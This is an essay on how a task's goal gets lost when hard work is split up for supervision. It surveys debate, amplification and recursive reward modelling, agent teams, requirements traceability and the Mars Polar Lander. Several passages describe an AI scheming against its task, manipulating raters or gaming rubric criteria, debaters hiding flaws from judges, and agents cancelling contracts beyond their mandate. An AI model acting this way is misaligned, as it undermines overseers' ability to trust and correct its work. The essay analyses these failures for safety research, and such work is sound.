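# How the goal of a hard task gets lost when the task is split for supervision

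## Why hard tasks are split for supervision, and what can go missing

Decomposition-based oversight is used to supervise work that is too large or difficult for one person to judge as a whole. A supervisor splits the task into parts, judges each part or has a weaker AI system judge it, and combines the judgements. AI safety researchers proposed several versions in 2018 as ways to train systems that might become more capable than their supervisors. By 2026, commercial coding agents were splitting their work in similar ways, mostly to save time. A typical failure of this method is that every part can pass while the complete result misses the original goal. The original goal is what the person who set the task wants, including limits and expectations they never stated. Intent loss is a difference between that goal and the goal that the parts together serve.

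### The supervision problem

Training an AI system on a task requires a signal of how well it did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image. Neither works for economic policy or the security of a large computer network, because no single person can take in enough of the situation to judge the system's behaviour, and the outcome arrives years too late to learn from. Developers then tend to use a measurable proxy, such as user-reported satisfaction in place of long-term benefit to society. A system strongly optimized for such a proxy may learn to only appear beneficial, or to manipulate its users into giving high ratings.

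Size is only one reason a task can be hard to supervise. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) also lists work that is extremely technical, such as machine code, and work whose effects come late, such as releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Lack of criteria alone does not make a task hard to supervise. People easily recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, even though nobody can define exactly what one looks like. Judging what many experiments imply about the safety of the next AI model is harder to supervise.

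Unstated expectations make the problem worse. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent carrying out a social science research project. The brief names a question and perhaps some data, but it probably does not tell the agent not to calculate hundreds of subgroup statistics and write up the most surprising one. An expert who reads the finished paper sees one reasonable analysis and has little way of knowing how many others the agent discarded.

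There is some direct evidence that people miss what nothing prompts them to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code that passed the available checks despite a silent defect. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. The tasks were small enough for a laboratory study, so their size is unlikely to explain the misses.

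A larger study also gives reason to doubt that smaller pieces are automatically easier to judge. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgements on 3,957 safety-related items. These were harder than typical cases, because the team had chosen datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. Committees of three unaided raters got 62.5% right, against 65.3% for an AI model. In another condition, a model divided each item into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Committee accuracy rose slightly overall, to 64.5%, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that the same model got wrong when working alone. On one dataset the model had already answered 96% of the subtasks, so the raters were mostly reading its work. The comparison is observational, and the splitting may not have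 caused the drop in accuracy, but the result is a reason to be wary of splits in which the supervised system does most of the answering.

The case for splitting tasks depends on two assumptions from 2018. Leike and colleagues assumed that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy. Both assumptions are plausible for much ordinary work, though Bowkis and colleagues warn that errors in the parts may be correlated.

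### Four proposals from 2018

In the version of iterated amplification that Christiano and colleagues published at OpenAI in October 2018, a person starts with a question that is too hard to answer alone. The person poses subquestions one at a time, a copy of the current model answers each, and the person then answers the original question. The model is trained to give in one step the answer that the person and the copies reached together, which makes its copies better assistants for the next round. To compare two designs for a public transit system, the person might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, and then split the question of usefulness into routes, capacity and reliability. There is no outside measure of a good answer. The goal is only implicit in how the person splits the question and weighs the answers, so a consideration that the person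 neither asks about nor brings in at the end never reaches the model. In the 2018 experiments, which covered five toy problems such as finding shortest paths in a graph, the model learned almost as fast as it did when trained on known answers. A hand-written program did the splitting, so it remained open whether people can split real tasks well.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in November 2018, splits the evaluation of a result. A reward model learns to imitate a user's feedback, and its scores are used to train an agent. When the user cannot evaluate the agent's work unaided, agents trained earlier on narrower tasks help. If the agent writes a fantasy novel, the helpers would summarise the plot, check the spelling, follow the development of the characters and assess the flow of the prose, and the user would score the novel using their reports.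 Leike and colleagues anticipated one form of intent loss, warning that the split of the evaluation "needs to be exhaustive" because the new agent might push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. They suggested that one agent propose the split and another look for aspects it leaves out. They left open whether small mistakes by the helpers grow into larger ones at higher levels of the recursion.

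*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, May 2018) is the oldest of these papers. It describes a method in which two AI agents argue for different answers before a human judge, each trying to win. Asked where to go on holiday, one agent says Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The full reason for the right answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path through it. Because each agent picks the strongest move it can find, that path counts as evidence about the whole tree. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical question.

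The non-profit Ought called the general idea factored cognition in a talk in May 2018 and in the project that followed. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks what a person could answer in 15 minutes with 100 fast assistants who are just as able and also have 15 minutes each, and then what happens if every assistant has 100 assistants too. Contributors work on small, mostly context-free tasks and "don't know the big picture". Ought later explained in a tutorial that splitting the work lets people supervise the steps of the reasoning directly instead of only the final result. But it also leaves contributors at the bottom of the tree unable to notice that the question has drifted.

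Debate has had the most theoretical attention since, and that work shows how much depends on the way a task is split. In recursive debate, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subquestions so hard that the opponent cannot find the flaw, even knowing that there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offered a partial remedy, and Li and colleagues improved on it in October 2026. In their protocol, one debater, Alice, splits a claim into sub-claims, and the other, Bob, either shows that the split is too sensitive to small errors or picks a sub-claim to contest. Suppose both accept that a claim holds if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and Alice lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half do, so at least one sixth of all the papers are false entries on Alice's list. If Bob picks a paper at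 random from the list, he catches a false entry with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. Ten independent draws would catch at least one at least 94% of the time. If Alice had instead listed 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn the result and Bob would have to check all 50, so the protocol lets him reject that split.

The guarantee holds only if the rule that combines answers on the sub-claims into an answer on the claim gives the right answer whenever the sub-answers are right. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify this. The condition matters a great deal for intent loss, because the mathematics covers false answers to the parts but assumes someone has already established that the parts together settle the question that was asked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 results from four oversight games in which every protocol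 succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger, although debate did best of the protocols at a fixed gap in skill.

### Agent teams and scoring rubrics in 2026

Today's agent teams split tasks to save time and to keep the main agent's working memory from filling up, reasons that have little to do with supervision. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all support. A main agent, or orchestrator, divides the task among executors, which work in parallel, each with its own separate context, and return short summaries. On 166 office-type tasks, delegation usually raised costs. Most of the open-source models succeeded more often and finished faster with delegation, while the closed-source ones did worse on both measures.

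*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a team of agents that writes computer-checkable proofs. An executor in this team has no access to the orchestrator's conversation and acts only on the instructions, notes and files it receives. If the user mentioned a limit in that conversation, the executor can respect it only if the orchestrator includes it in the hand-over, which is the passing of a part of the task, with its instructions and context, from one agent or person to another. Likewise, when the executor reports back, the orchestrator cannot see what the summary leaves out.

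Scoring rubrics split up the judging of a task but not the task itself. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as an explicit set of criteria that evaluators can check independently of one another. Developers use rubrics to grade and train models. In the usual training recipe, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains it, someone writes a list of criteria for each prompt, a language model grades the answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies. Some rubrics try to include what users expect but don't say, which Chen and colleagues class as a separate type.

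Rubric training has already produced a case of what Leike and colleagues feared. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from an earlier finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before the training. The trained model improved mostly on criteria that checked whether an answer was complete or contained some item. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to important failures that the rubrics did not mention. Judges without a rubric have biases too, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but its direction is what one would expect if training improves answers on the listed criteria while making them worse in other ways.

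### A running example: the software subscriptions

A modest office task shows how this happens without any advanced AI. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, a paper built around a training experiment, imagine asking an agent to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which to renew, renegotiate or cancel. They break the task into eight steps:

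1. Find the contracts and the finance workbook that records spending.
2. Establish the criteria for the decision: the budget target, the usage thresholds and the notice periods for cancelling.
3. List the active subscriptions with their renewal dates.
4. Collect usage figures for each tool from its administration page.
5. Put the figures on a common footing, since some vendors bill monthly and others yearly, some per user and others at a flat rate.
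6. Set spending against usage, and mark tools that look underused or redundant.
7. Look into edge cases, such as a tool that few people open but that supports a critical integration (a connection through which one program relies on another).
8. Write the recommendation to renew, renegotiate or cancel.

Each step is a subgoal, a smaller part of a parent goal, and most subgoals divide further. For example, collecting usage figures means finding each administration page, exporting reports, dealing with tools that have no export function, and merging the results. Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed one real task from their collection and counted 53 goals, nested up to ten levels deep.

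The eight steps describe the work, but they do not state everything that someone like the company's finance director would want from it. Those wants need to be written as requirements, each a statement of what the result must do, be or avoid that can be checked separately. The ten requirements below are invented for illustration and do not come from Ritchie and colleagues.

- R1. Cover every subscription that the company pays for, including those that staff charge to company cards.
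- R2. Give each subscription exactly one recommendation: renew, renegotiate or cancel.
- R3. Bring total yearly spending on subscriptions to the budget target or below.
- R4. Deliver each recommendation before the contract's notice deadline, the last day on which the company can stop an automatic renewal.
- R5. Count all use of a tool, including use through service accounts, which are logins that belong to programs instead of people.
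- R6. Break no integration that a retained tool needs.
- R7. Compare costs on one basis, the full yearly cost to the company.
- R8. Cancel no tool that holds records the company must keep, unless someone has first secured a copy.
- R9. Recommend only: the agent itself cancels nothing, signs nothing and contacts no vendor.
- R10. Support each recommendation with evidence that a reader can find in the source documents.

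Only R2 appears in the wording of the task. The finance director would probably mention R3 and R4 if asked, but might never think to mention R5, R8 or R9. R3 depends on the sum of all the recommendations, and R6 depends on which other tools the company keeps. Both describe whole-level properties, which are properties of the complete result that nobody can determine from any single part.

### Three forms of intent loss, and two other failures

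Intent loss is an omission when something in the original goal is missing from every part of the split task, and an alteration when it appears in a part but in changed form. It can also be an added assumption, which is something that the person who set the task neither wanted nor confirmed.

Ritchie and colleagues describe four ways in which the subscription review can go wrong. They sort these by which of the agent's abilities broke down, but one can equally sort them by what happened to the goal. In one case, the agent converts every contract to a monthly cost, which makes comparison easy but hides the fact that an annual contract renews automatically next week. This alters the goal from "compare the contracts" to "compare the monthly prices", which undermines R4. In another, the agent cancels a cheap, little-used tool to close the budget gap and silently breaks an integration that a retained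 tool depends on. This is an omission, because the budget part never included R6. In a third, the agent builds its spending list from the finance workbook. The list is consistent and looks finished, but the agent has added the assumption that every subscription appears in the workbook, and those paid by card do not (R1).

The remaining case is harder to classify. While collecting usage figures, the agent notices that most of the activity on one tool comes from service accounts, but it then passes on only the human logins, so a heavily used tool looks dormant. This could be called an omission, because a fact was left out, or an alteration, because "usage" came to mean "usage by people". The boundary is not sharp, and the choice matters little. Distinguishing the forms is useful mainly because they tend to leave different traces: an omission leaves a requirement that no part covers, an alteration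 leaves a part whose wording differs from its source, and an added assumption leaves a part containing a condition that has no source.

Losing the goal in the split is different from an executor doing its part badly. An executor told to list every subscription with its notice deadline might copy 13 March as 31 March. It received the goal intact but made a mistake in carrying it out. The test is whether the assembled result would have met the goal if every executor had followed its instructions perfectly. If not, the goal was lost in the split. Otherwise, the fault lies in the execution. The distinction matters because a better executor would avoid the copying error but would not recover the contract that disappeared into a monthly average. It may even do harm by pursuing a defective instruction more effectively. The test applies to executors; an incompetent orchestrator is a common cause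 of intent loss.

An executor may also pursue aims of its own. Bowkis and colleagues count an agent as scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They set aside deliberate sabotage of research to argue that badly misleading safety assessments can arise without it. An executor that understates a tool's cost because it wants to keep using that tool has received the goal, perhaps intact, and works against it, so comparing its instructions with the original goal will not reveal the problem. The two failures can occur together, since a scheming orchestrator could leave R6 out on purpose. Checking the parts against the requirements would still expose the gap, but not the motive.

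### The order of the work

Preserving the goal of a task that is split takes eight steps. First, someone records the goal as requirements, each with its source. The orchestrator then divides the task and decides where to stop dividing. Before any executor starts, someone tests whether the subgoals add up to the goal. The orchestrator hands over each part together with its purpose, reviewers judge the results one at a time, and someone combines the results and verdicts. Someone then checks the assembled result against the original goal, because by then everyone involved has been looking at parts. Finally, someone audits the split to find the step at which a requirement went missing.

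## Recording the goal and tracing every part back to it

Checking whether a split has kept the goal requires a written goal and a way to connect each part to it. Software engineers use the term requirements traceability for the ability to follow a requirement back to its source and forward through design, construction and use. A trace link is one recorded connection, either between a requirement and its source or between a requirement and the part that implements it or the test that checks it.

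### Tracing back and tracing forward

Gotel and Finkelstein (1994), in *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem*, distinguished two kinds of traceability, one on each side of the requirements specification, the document that lists what a system must do. Pre-specification traceability leads from a listed requirement back to the people, meetings and regulations behind it, while post-specification traceability leads forward to designs, code and tests. In studies involving over 100 practitioners, they found that most of the problems blamed on poor traceability came from weak pre-specification traceability. In the subscription review, tracing forward shows which part collects the usage figures, and tracing back shows who wanted usage counted and whether that person meant logins by people or all use.

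Finkelstein (1991), in *Tracing Back from Requirements*, had already explained why tracing backward is harder. Designs, programs and test plans each have a defined relation to the specification. But a requirement often results from merging the statements of several people who may disagree, and the merged sentence no longer shows who wanted what. R3, the budget requirement, might combine the finance director's target with a department head's request to leave the engineering tools alone. Once someone has written "bring spending to the target", no later comparison with R3 can recover that request. Finkelstein noted that teams tend to stop tracing at the client's signature on the specification. Formal methods can prove that a program matches its specification but not that the specification matches what people wanted.

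Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues reviewed 67 articles and interviewed ten practitioners from five companies for *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability*. They list 13 uses and nine benefits of tracing requirements back to their sources. The most common use in both the articles and the interviews is finding where a requirement came from in order to understand it. Two of the benefits, finding missing requirements and finding unnecessary ones, bear directly on intent loss. If something a client said has no link to the specification, a requirement may be missing. If a requirement has no recorded source, it may be unnecessary, or it may rest on something an engineer knew and never wrote down. Only one article and one interviewee mentioned finding missing requirements, and no interviewee mentioned finding unnecessary ones. The reasoning is still sound, but few teams seem to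 use trace links this way.

### What to write down

An agent that has never dealt with the finance director could misread most of a bare list like R1 to R10. Each requirement also needs five more entries: its source, the reason for it, its limits, what would count as failure, and an owner who answers for it. The requirements and the entries below are invented.

| | R3: total spending | R5: all use of a tool |
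|---|---|---|
| Source | Finance director, at the budget meeting | Head of engineering, commenting on last year's review |
| Reason | The company has promised the savings to another department | Last year someone cancelled a tool that ran the nightly backups, because no person ever logged in |
| Limits | Does not justify breaking an integration (R6) or losing records (R8) | Covers the past 12 months |
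| Failure | The retained subscriptions together cost more than the target | A tool that other programs use every day appears as unused |
| Owner | Whoever approves the final list | Whoever collects the usage figures |

The reason is the entry that people most often leave out, and it is most useful when something unexpected happens. For example, a vendor might report only the number of automated requests its tool received, not logins or service accounts. The wording of R5 doesn't quite cover that case, but an executor who has read about the backups will know to count the requests. The limits help when requirements conflict, as R3 and R6 do when the cheapest tool to cancel is one that another tool relies on. The failure entry gives a reviewer something specific to look for.

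*Intent Specifications* (Leveson, 2000) proposes a format for specifying engineered systems whose central idea is to keep reasons next to requirements. Ordinary specifications describe what a system does and how, but readers can rarely work out the purpose from that because the same instruction could serve several purposes. An intent specification has levels that run from the system's purpose down to its detailed design and operation. Links connect each design decision to the goals and constraints it serves, and each level also includes plans for checking its decisions and the results of those checks. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter by Leveson, calls for a "seamless and gapless record" from the high-level requirements to the components, with reasons that anyone reviewing or changing the design can easily find.

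Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist, in *Reducing the Effects of Requirements Changes through System Design*, tried the format on the control software of a NASA robot for servicing the Space Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Their example shows that engineers can write such a specification for real software. They did not compare it with similar projects that had no such specification, so the example gives little idea of how many errors the format prevents.

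### A trace matrix for the subscription review

A trace matrix is a table with a row for each requirement, a column for each part, and a mark wherever a part is supposed to serve a requirement. The matrix below covers the eight steps of the subscription review, plus a ninth part that an orchestrator might add, which is to ask vendors for quotes on cheaper plans.

| | 1 Find documents | 2 Set criteria | 3 List renewals | 4 Collect usage | 5 Convert costs | 6 Compare | 7 Edge cases | 8 Write up | 9 Ask vendors |
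|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Every subscription | ● | | ● | | | | | | |
| R2 One recommendation each | | | | | | | | ● | |
| R3 Budget target | | ● | | | | ● | | ● | |
| R4 Notice deadlines | | ● | ● | | | | | | |
| R5 All use | | | | ● | | | | | |
| R6 Integrations | | | | | | | ● | | |
| R7 Yearly cost | | | | | ● | | | | |
| R8 Records | | | | | | | | | |
| R9 Recommend only | | | | | | | | | |
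| R10 Evidence | | | | | | | | | |

An empty row means that no part serves the requirement, and three rows are empty here. No step includes a search for records that the company must keep (R8), no instruction forbids the agents from acting on their own recommendations (R9), and no step requires executors to note where they found each figure (R10). Anyone can find these omissions in a minute without knowing much about software contracts.

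An empty column means that a part serves no recorded requirement. Nobody asked for part 9, and it breaks R9, which rules out contact with vendors. But a part with an empty column may still be worth keeping. A quote would support a recommendation to renegotiate, and the finance director may want quotes and have forgotten to mention them. The orchestrator should ask before anyone writes to a vendor.

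The matrix is also useful when the goal changes. If the finance director lowers the budget target halfway through, the row for R3 shows that parts 2, 6 and 8 need another look. In *Semantic Decoupling*, Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist similarly used traceability matrices to evaluate how sensitive a design is to changes in its requirements.

The matrix cannot show whether a linked part does what the requirement needs. R4 looks well covered because it has two marks, but part 2 establishes the notice periods, part 3 lists the renewal dates, and neither works out the deadlines. If a contract renews on 1 June and requires 60 days' notice, the company has to cancel by 2 April. A recommendation that arrives in May is useless, even though both executors followed their instructions. R1 has the same problem, because part 1 relies on a workbook that omits card payments. Whether the linked parts would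 together satisfy a requirement is a logical question that needs its own test. Replacing each mark with the wording of the requirement and the instruction side by side does help, since a reader can then at least see that "notice deadline" has turned into "renewal date".

### The Mars Polar Lander

A sentence that was in one list of requirements but left out of the next probably contributed to the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999, went silent as planned before entering the atmosphere, and never made contact again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, set up a review board and published its findings in *Report on the Loss of Mars Polar Lander / Deep Space 2* (2000). The board concluded that the software had probably shut down the descent engines too early. It had no flight data from the descent to confirm this and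 could not rule out other causes, but it had little doubt that this was the probable cause. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists six other causes that the board considered plausible, including a landing site the lander could not survive and a parachute or backshell that struck the lander.

Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. But the legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and the movement usually made the sensors give a false touchdown signal. In tests, the signal lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds on average.

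The system-level requirements called for the software to read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander entered the atmosphere so that the load on the processor would stay constant. Under the same requirements, use of the data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height the project later raised to 40 metres. JPL found that the software requirements included all of this except the sentence about altitude.

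The software treated two positive readings in a row, 10 milliseconds apart, as a touchdown, so a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always register as one. The software would store that touchdown and never clear it. At 40 metres, it checked for sensors that were stuck in the "on" position, but by then the false signal had passed and the sensor appeared to be working. Once the altitude condition was also met, the software would cut the engines, and the lander would fall the remaining distance and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. Engineers later tested a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, by unfolding its legs twice under Mars-like temperatures. Each time, at least one leg gave a signal that would have caused the early shutdown.

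The board's report sets the two lists of requirements side by side and marks the missing sentence with an X. A trace matrix could have shown the same gap before launch, but only if that sentence had its own row. The sentence was part of a numbered requirement whose other sentences did reach the software team, so a matrix with one row per numbered requirement would have shown the whole requirement as covered. Each requirement should therefore be a single statement that can be checked separately.

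Copying the sentence across might not have been enough either, because it didn't mention the failed sensors and false signals it was meant to guard against. The software did wait until 40 metres before acting on a touchdown signal, but it acted on one it had stored earlier. A programmer who had never heard of the false signal could reasonably have thought that this met the requirement. A short note of the reason, such as "unfolding the legs can trigger a false touchdown signal", would have made that reading much harder to defend.

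The missing sentence also weakened the tests, because testers checked the software against its stated requirements. They tried a sensor that was permanently on, and the software correctly ignored it, which gave the engineers some confidence, but nobody tried a signal that came and went. A test of the legs on 4 June 1998, with the flight software running, might have revealed the fault, but the sensors were wrongly connected because of an error in a wiring drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads, and the sensors registered a touchdown. They did not repeat the unfolding of the legs, which would have produced the false signal. The fault came to light after the loss, when an engineer testing the 2001 lander pressed a touchdown button too soon, let go of it, and was surprised to see the engines shut down early.

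### Requirements that belong to no single part

Some people on the project knew about the false signal. A leg test had shown it on 16 June 1997, two weeks before a review of the touchdown code that the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. JPL suggested several reasons why the knowledge may not have been passed on. The mechanical engineers may not have reported their results in time. A systems engineer who heard about them might have assumed that the altitude rule had solved the problem. The software team may not have told the mechanical engineers how their code detected a touchdown. Protection against a false landing depended on legs, sensors and software together, so each group could reasonably think that another was handling it.

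Social psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when people who would step in alone fail to do so in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar happens in teams of AI agents. In the software tasks, a project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. All nine agents ran on the same Claude model. For comparison, a single agent did the whole task.

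One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget was enough to treat only 14. The experiment therefore measured which goal was sacrificed.

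In the teams it was more often safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the other models. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, is evidently a poor way to predict how a team will do on another task.

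The brief included the safety goal, and the agents knew about both goals. But in the sepsis task, agents in teams ran the assembled program on real data less often than the single agent did. They also noticed missed patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix the problem when they did notice. In ordinary teams, at least one agent observed the harm in an average of 27% of sepsis runs and 7% of news runs. Srinivasan and colleagues calculated that differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, which was not statistically significant. They assigned the team designs at random but only observed the agents' behaviour, so even the sepsis figure does not prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap.

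They then tried to close the gap. In one design, the manager named a coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and free to change any file. In another, before dividing the task, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and gave the document to every coder. The table shows how much each design improved the safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models.

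| Design | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable approach. Having agents review one another's modules did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for that safety did not reliably close it either, roughly as one would expect if responsibility diffuses. The lead alone worked well for sepsis but made almost no difference on the news task. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead brought teams running on Opus 4.1 above the level of the single agent. The document seems to work differently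 from the lead. It did not make the sepsis teams test more, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious within their own modules.

These results support naming an owner and writing down the requirement, but all the models came from one developer. More importantly, Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice between safety and cost as the standard. When two goals cannot both be met, a team that favours the budget has lost the original goal only if the person who set the task cared more about safety. Recording under "limits" which requirement takes priority would settle this in advance.

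In the subscription review, R3 and R6 most obviously need owners. R3 is marked under three parts, but none of their executors is responsible for the total. Its owner should add up the recommendations, compare the sum with the target, and have the authority to reopen any part, since otherwise the owner could only report the problem. R9 is a prohibition that applies to everyone, so it belongs in the instructions for every part, and one owner should also check that nobody has broken it. Wide authority is risky because agents that take the initiative beyond their assigned scope can do harm. The owner of R3 may reopen the usage figures but may not cancel a contract to make the total match the target.

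### What trace links cost, and how they decay

The main objection to tracing every part back to the goal is that it takes a lot of work and the records go out of date. Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle (2024), in *A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability*, found plenty of support for this in 77 articles from three decades. The most common problems in those articles concern people. One person does the work of recording a link, often without knowing what it will be used for, and the benefit goes to someone else, who often can't create the link themselves. Many teams trace requirements back to their sources only when a regulator makes them.

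Links also need maintenance. Suppose the orchestrator merges the usage and comparison parts of the subscription review after a day's work. Every link to the old parts is now wrong, and R5 may have lost its only executor even though its row isn't empty. People who find outdated links often stop trusting even the correct ones, and then stop using them. Software can suggest links, but it makes errors, so someone has to check its suggestions. Mucha and colleagues describe the ideal as correct links that appear as a by-product of ordinary work, which no method had achieved.

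An AI orchestrator could come closer to that ideal because it already writes the instructions for each part and could note which requirement each instruction serves. Recording and updating the links would then take little extra work. But an orchestrator that has misunderstood R5 will probably confidently link it to the wrong part, so someone else should check at least the most important links.

It is harder to say whether tracing back to sources saves more than it costs. Mucha and colleagues cite studies in which correcting a problem with the requirements cost five to ten times as much once coding had begun. This is a reason to find such problems early, but not evidence that trace links find them. Most of the articles they reviewed propose new techniques, and few evaluate them in industry. Krause and colleagues, from the same research group, report that interviewees often asked how much tracing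 would improve their measures of process and software quality, and list this as a question for future research. The Mars Polar Lander shows how costly one missing link can be, but a single disaster is weak evidence about the average project.

A common compromise is selective tracing, in which a team decides beforehand what is worth tracing. The subscription review has ten requirements and nine parts, so its full matrix has only 90 cells and takes little work to fill in. With ten requirements, the 53-goal task that Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed would need 530 cells. If the review could trace only some of its requirements, R4, R8 and R9 would be good places to start, because a missed deadline, a lost record and an unauthorised cancellation are all hard to undo.

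## Dividing the task into subgoals and deciding where to stop

The eight steps of the subscription review were already fixed in the trace matrix, but an orchestrator has to choose such steps, and another could reasonably choose five or fifty. Human-factors specialists use hierarchical task analysis for this, a method Annett and Duncan developed in the 1960s for training plant operators. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, reports that it had been in continuous use for over thirty years. An analyst divides a goal into subgoals, adds a plan for when and in what order to pursue them, and repeats this for each subgoal until a stopping rule applies.

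### From a goal to subgoals

Earlier methods began by listing what workers did. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) explains that this works for repetitive jobs but can mislead for complex ones, where people reach the same goal in different ways on different days. The analyst therefore starts from the goal, preferably worded as an outcome that someone can check. For each subgoal, the analyst notes what triggers it, what the person does, and what feedback shows that they have succeeded.

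Annett warns that people often overlook feedback when they describe a task as an action ("do x") instead of a state to reach ("achieve state x"). "Collect usage figures" has this fault, because an executor that has downloaded a few reports has, in a sense, done it. "The company knows how much people and programs used each tool in the past 12 months" is clumsier, but the executor can check its work against it, and it includes R5, the requirement to count all use.

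A goal can be divided into stages or into the criteria it has to meet. Annett's example is arriving at a destination with minimum effort and without injury. Avoiding injury is a criterion rather than a stage, because the traveller has to do it throughout the journey. The eight steps of the subscription review are all stages, while R9 (recommend only) is a criterion, which is why its row in the matrix was empty. An orchestrator that divides a task only into stages will tend to leave such requirements out.

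Annett recommends agreeing on the goals with everyone who has a stake in the task, then showing them the draft. Reading it can make them realise that something could happen even though they have never known it to. The subgoals should also not overlap and should together make up the whole goal. This needs a separate test before any executor starts.

### The plan carries part of the goal

A plan can put subgoals in a fixed sequence, make one depend on circumstances, or require two at the same time. Annett reproduces Shepherd's analysis of work at a supermarket checkout, which has five subgoals: set up the till, deal with customers' purchases, close the till, clean the conveyor and refer to the supervisor. Under the plan, the cashier cleans the conveyor only after a spillage and calls the supervisor only about problems the cashier cannot solve. Annett describes such goals as latent until the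 condition arises. Someone who received the five subgoals without the plan would not know that two are latent, and might do those two every time or never.

A plan for the subscription review, also invented, could read as follows. Do steps 1 to 3 in order. If a contract's notice deadline falls before the review will end, take that contract through the remaining steps immediately. Collect usage figures (4) and convert costs (5) for every subscription, in either order, then compare them (6). Check for edge cases (7) for every tool marked for cancellation in the comparison. If an edge case means keeping a tool, recalculate the total, and return to the comparison if the total exceeds the budget target. Write up the recommendations (8) once the total is within the target.

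The table shows what can happen if an orchestrator keeps all eight steps but drops the conditions.

| Condition in the plan | Likely result without it | Requirement at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with early deadlines go first | Every contract waits for the final report, and some renew in the meantime | R4 |
| Step 7 covers every tool marked for cancelling | The executor looks into a few odd cases and leaves the rest | R6 |
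| Saving a tool reopens the comparison | Nobody recalculates the total | R3 |

Suppose the target is $400,000 and the comparison leaves $395,000 of subscriptions. The executor handling edge cases then keeps a $12,000 tool because it supports an integration, which brings the total to $407,000. Both executors did their parts correctly, but the review misses its target. The trace matrix does not help, because its row for R3 looks the same with or without the condition. One remedy is to treat each condition in the plan as a requirement, with its own row and an owner. This matters most for conditions that link two parts.

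### When to stop dividing

According to Annett, the 1967 rule is to stop dividing a subgoal when the probability of inadequate performance, *p*, times its cost, *c*, is acceptably low. The numbers below are invented, and the company accepts an expected loss of up to $250 per subgoal.

| | Convert all costs to yearly amounts | Make sure no cancelled tool holds the only copy of records the company must keep |
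|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 1 in 5 | 1 in 500 |
| Cost of failure | $500 | $400,000 |
| Probability × cost | $100 | $800 |
| Decision | Stop | Divide further |

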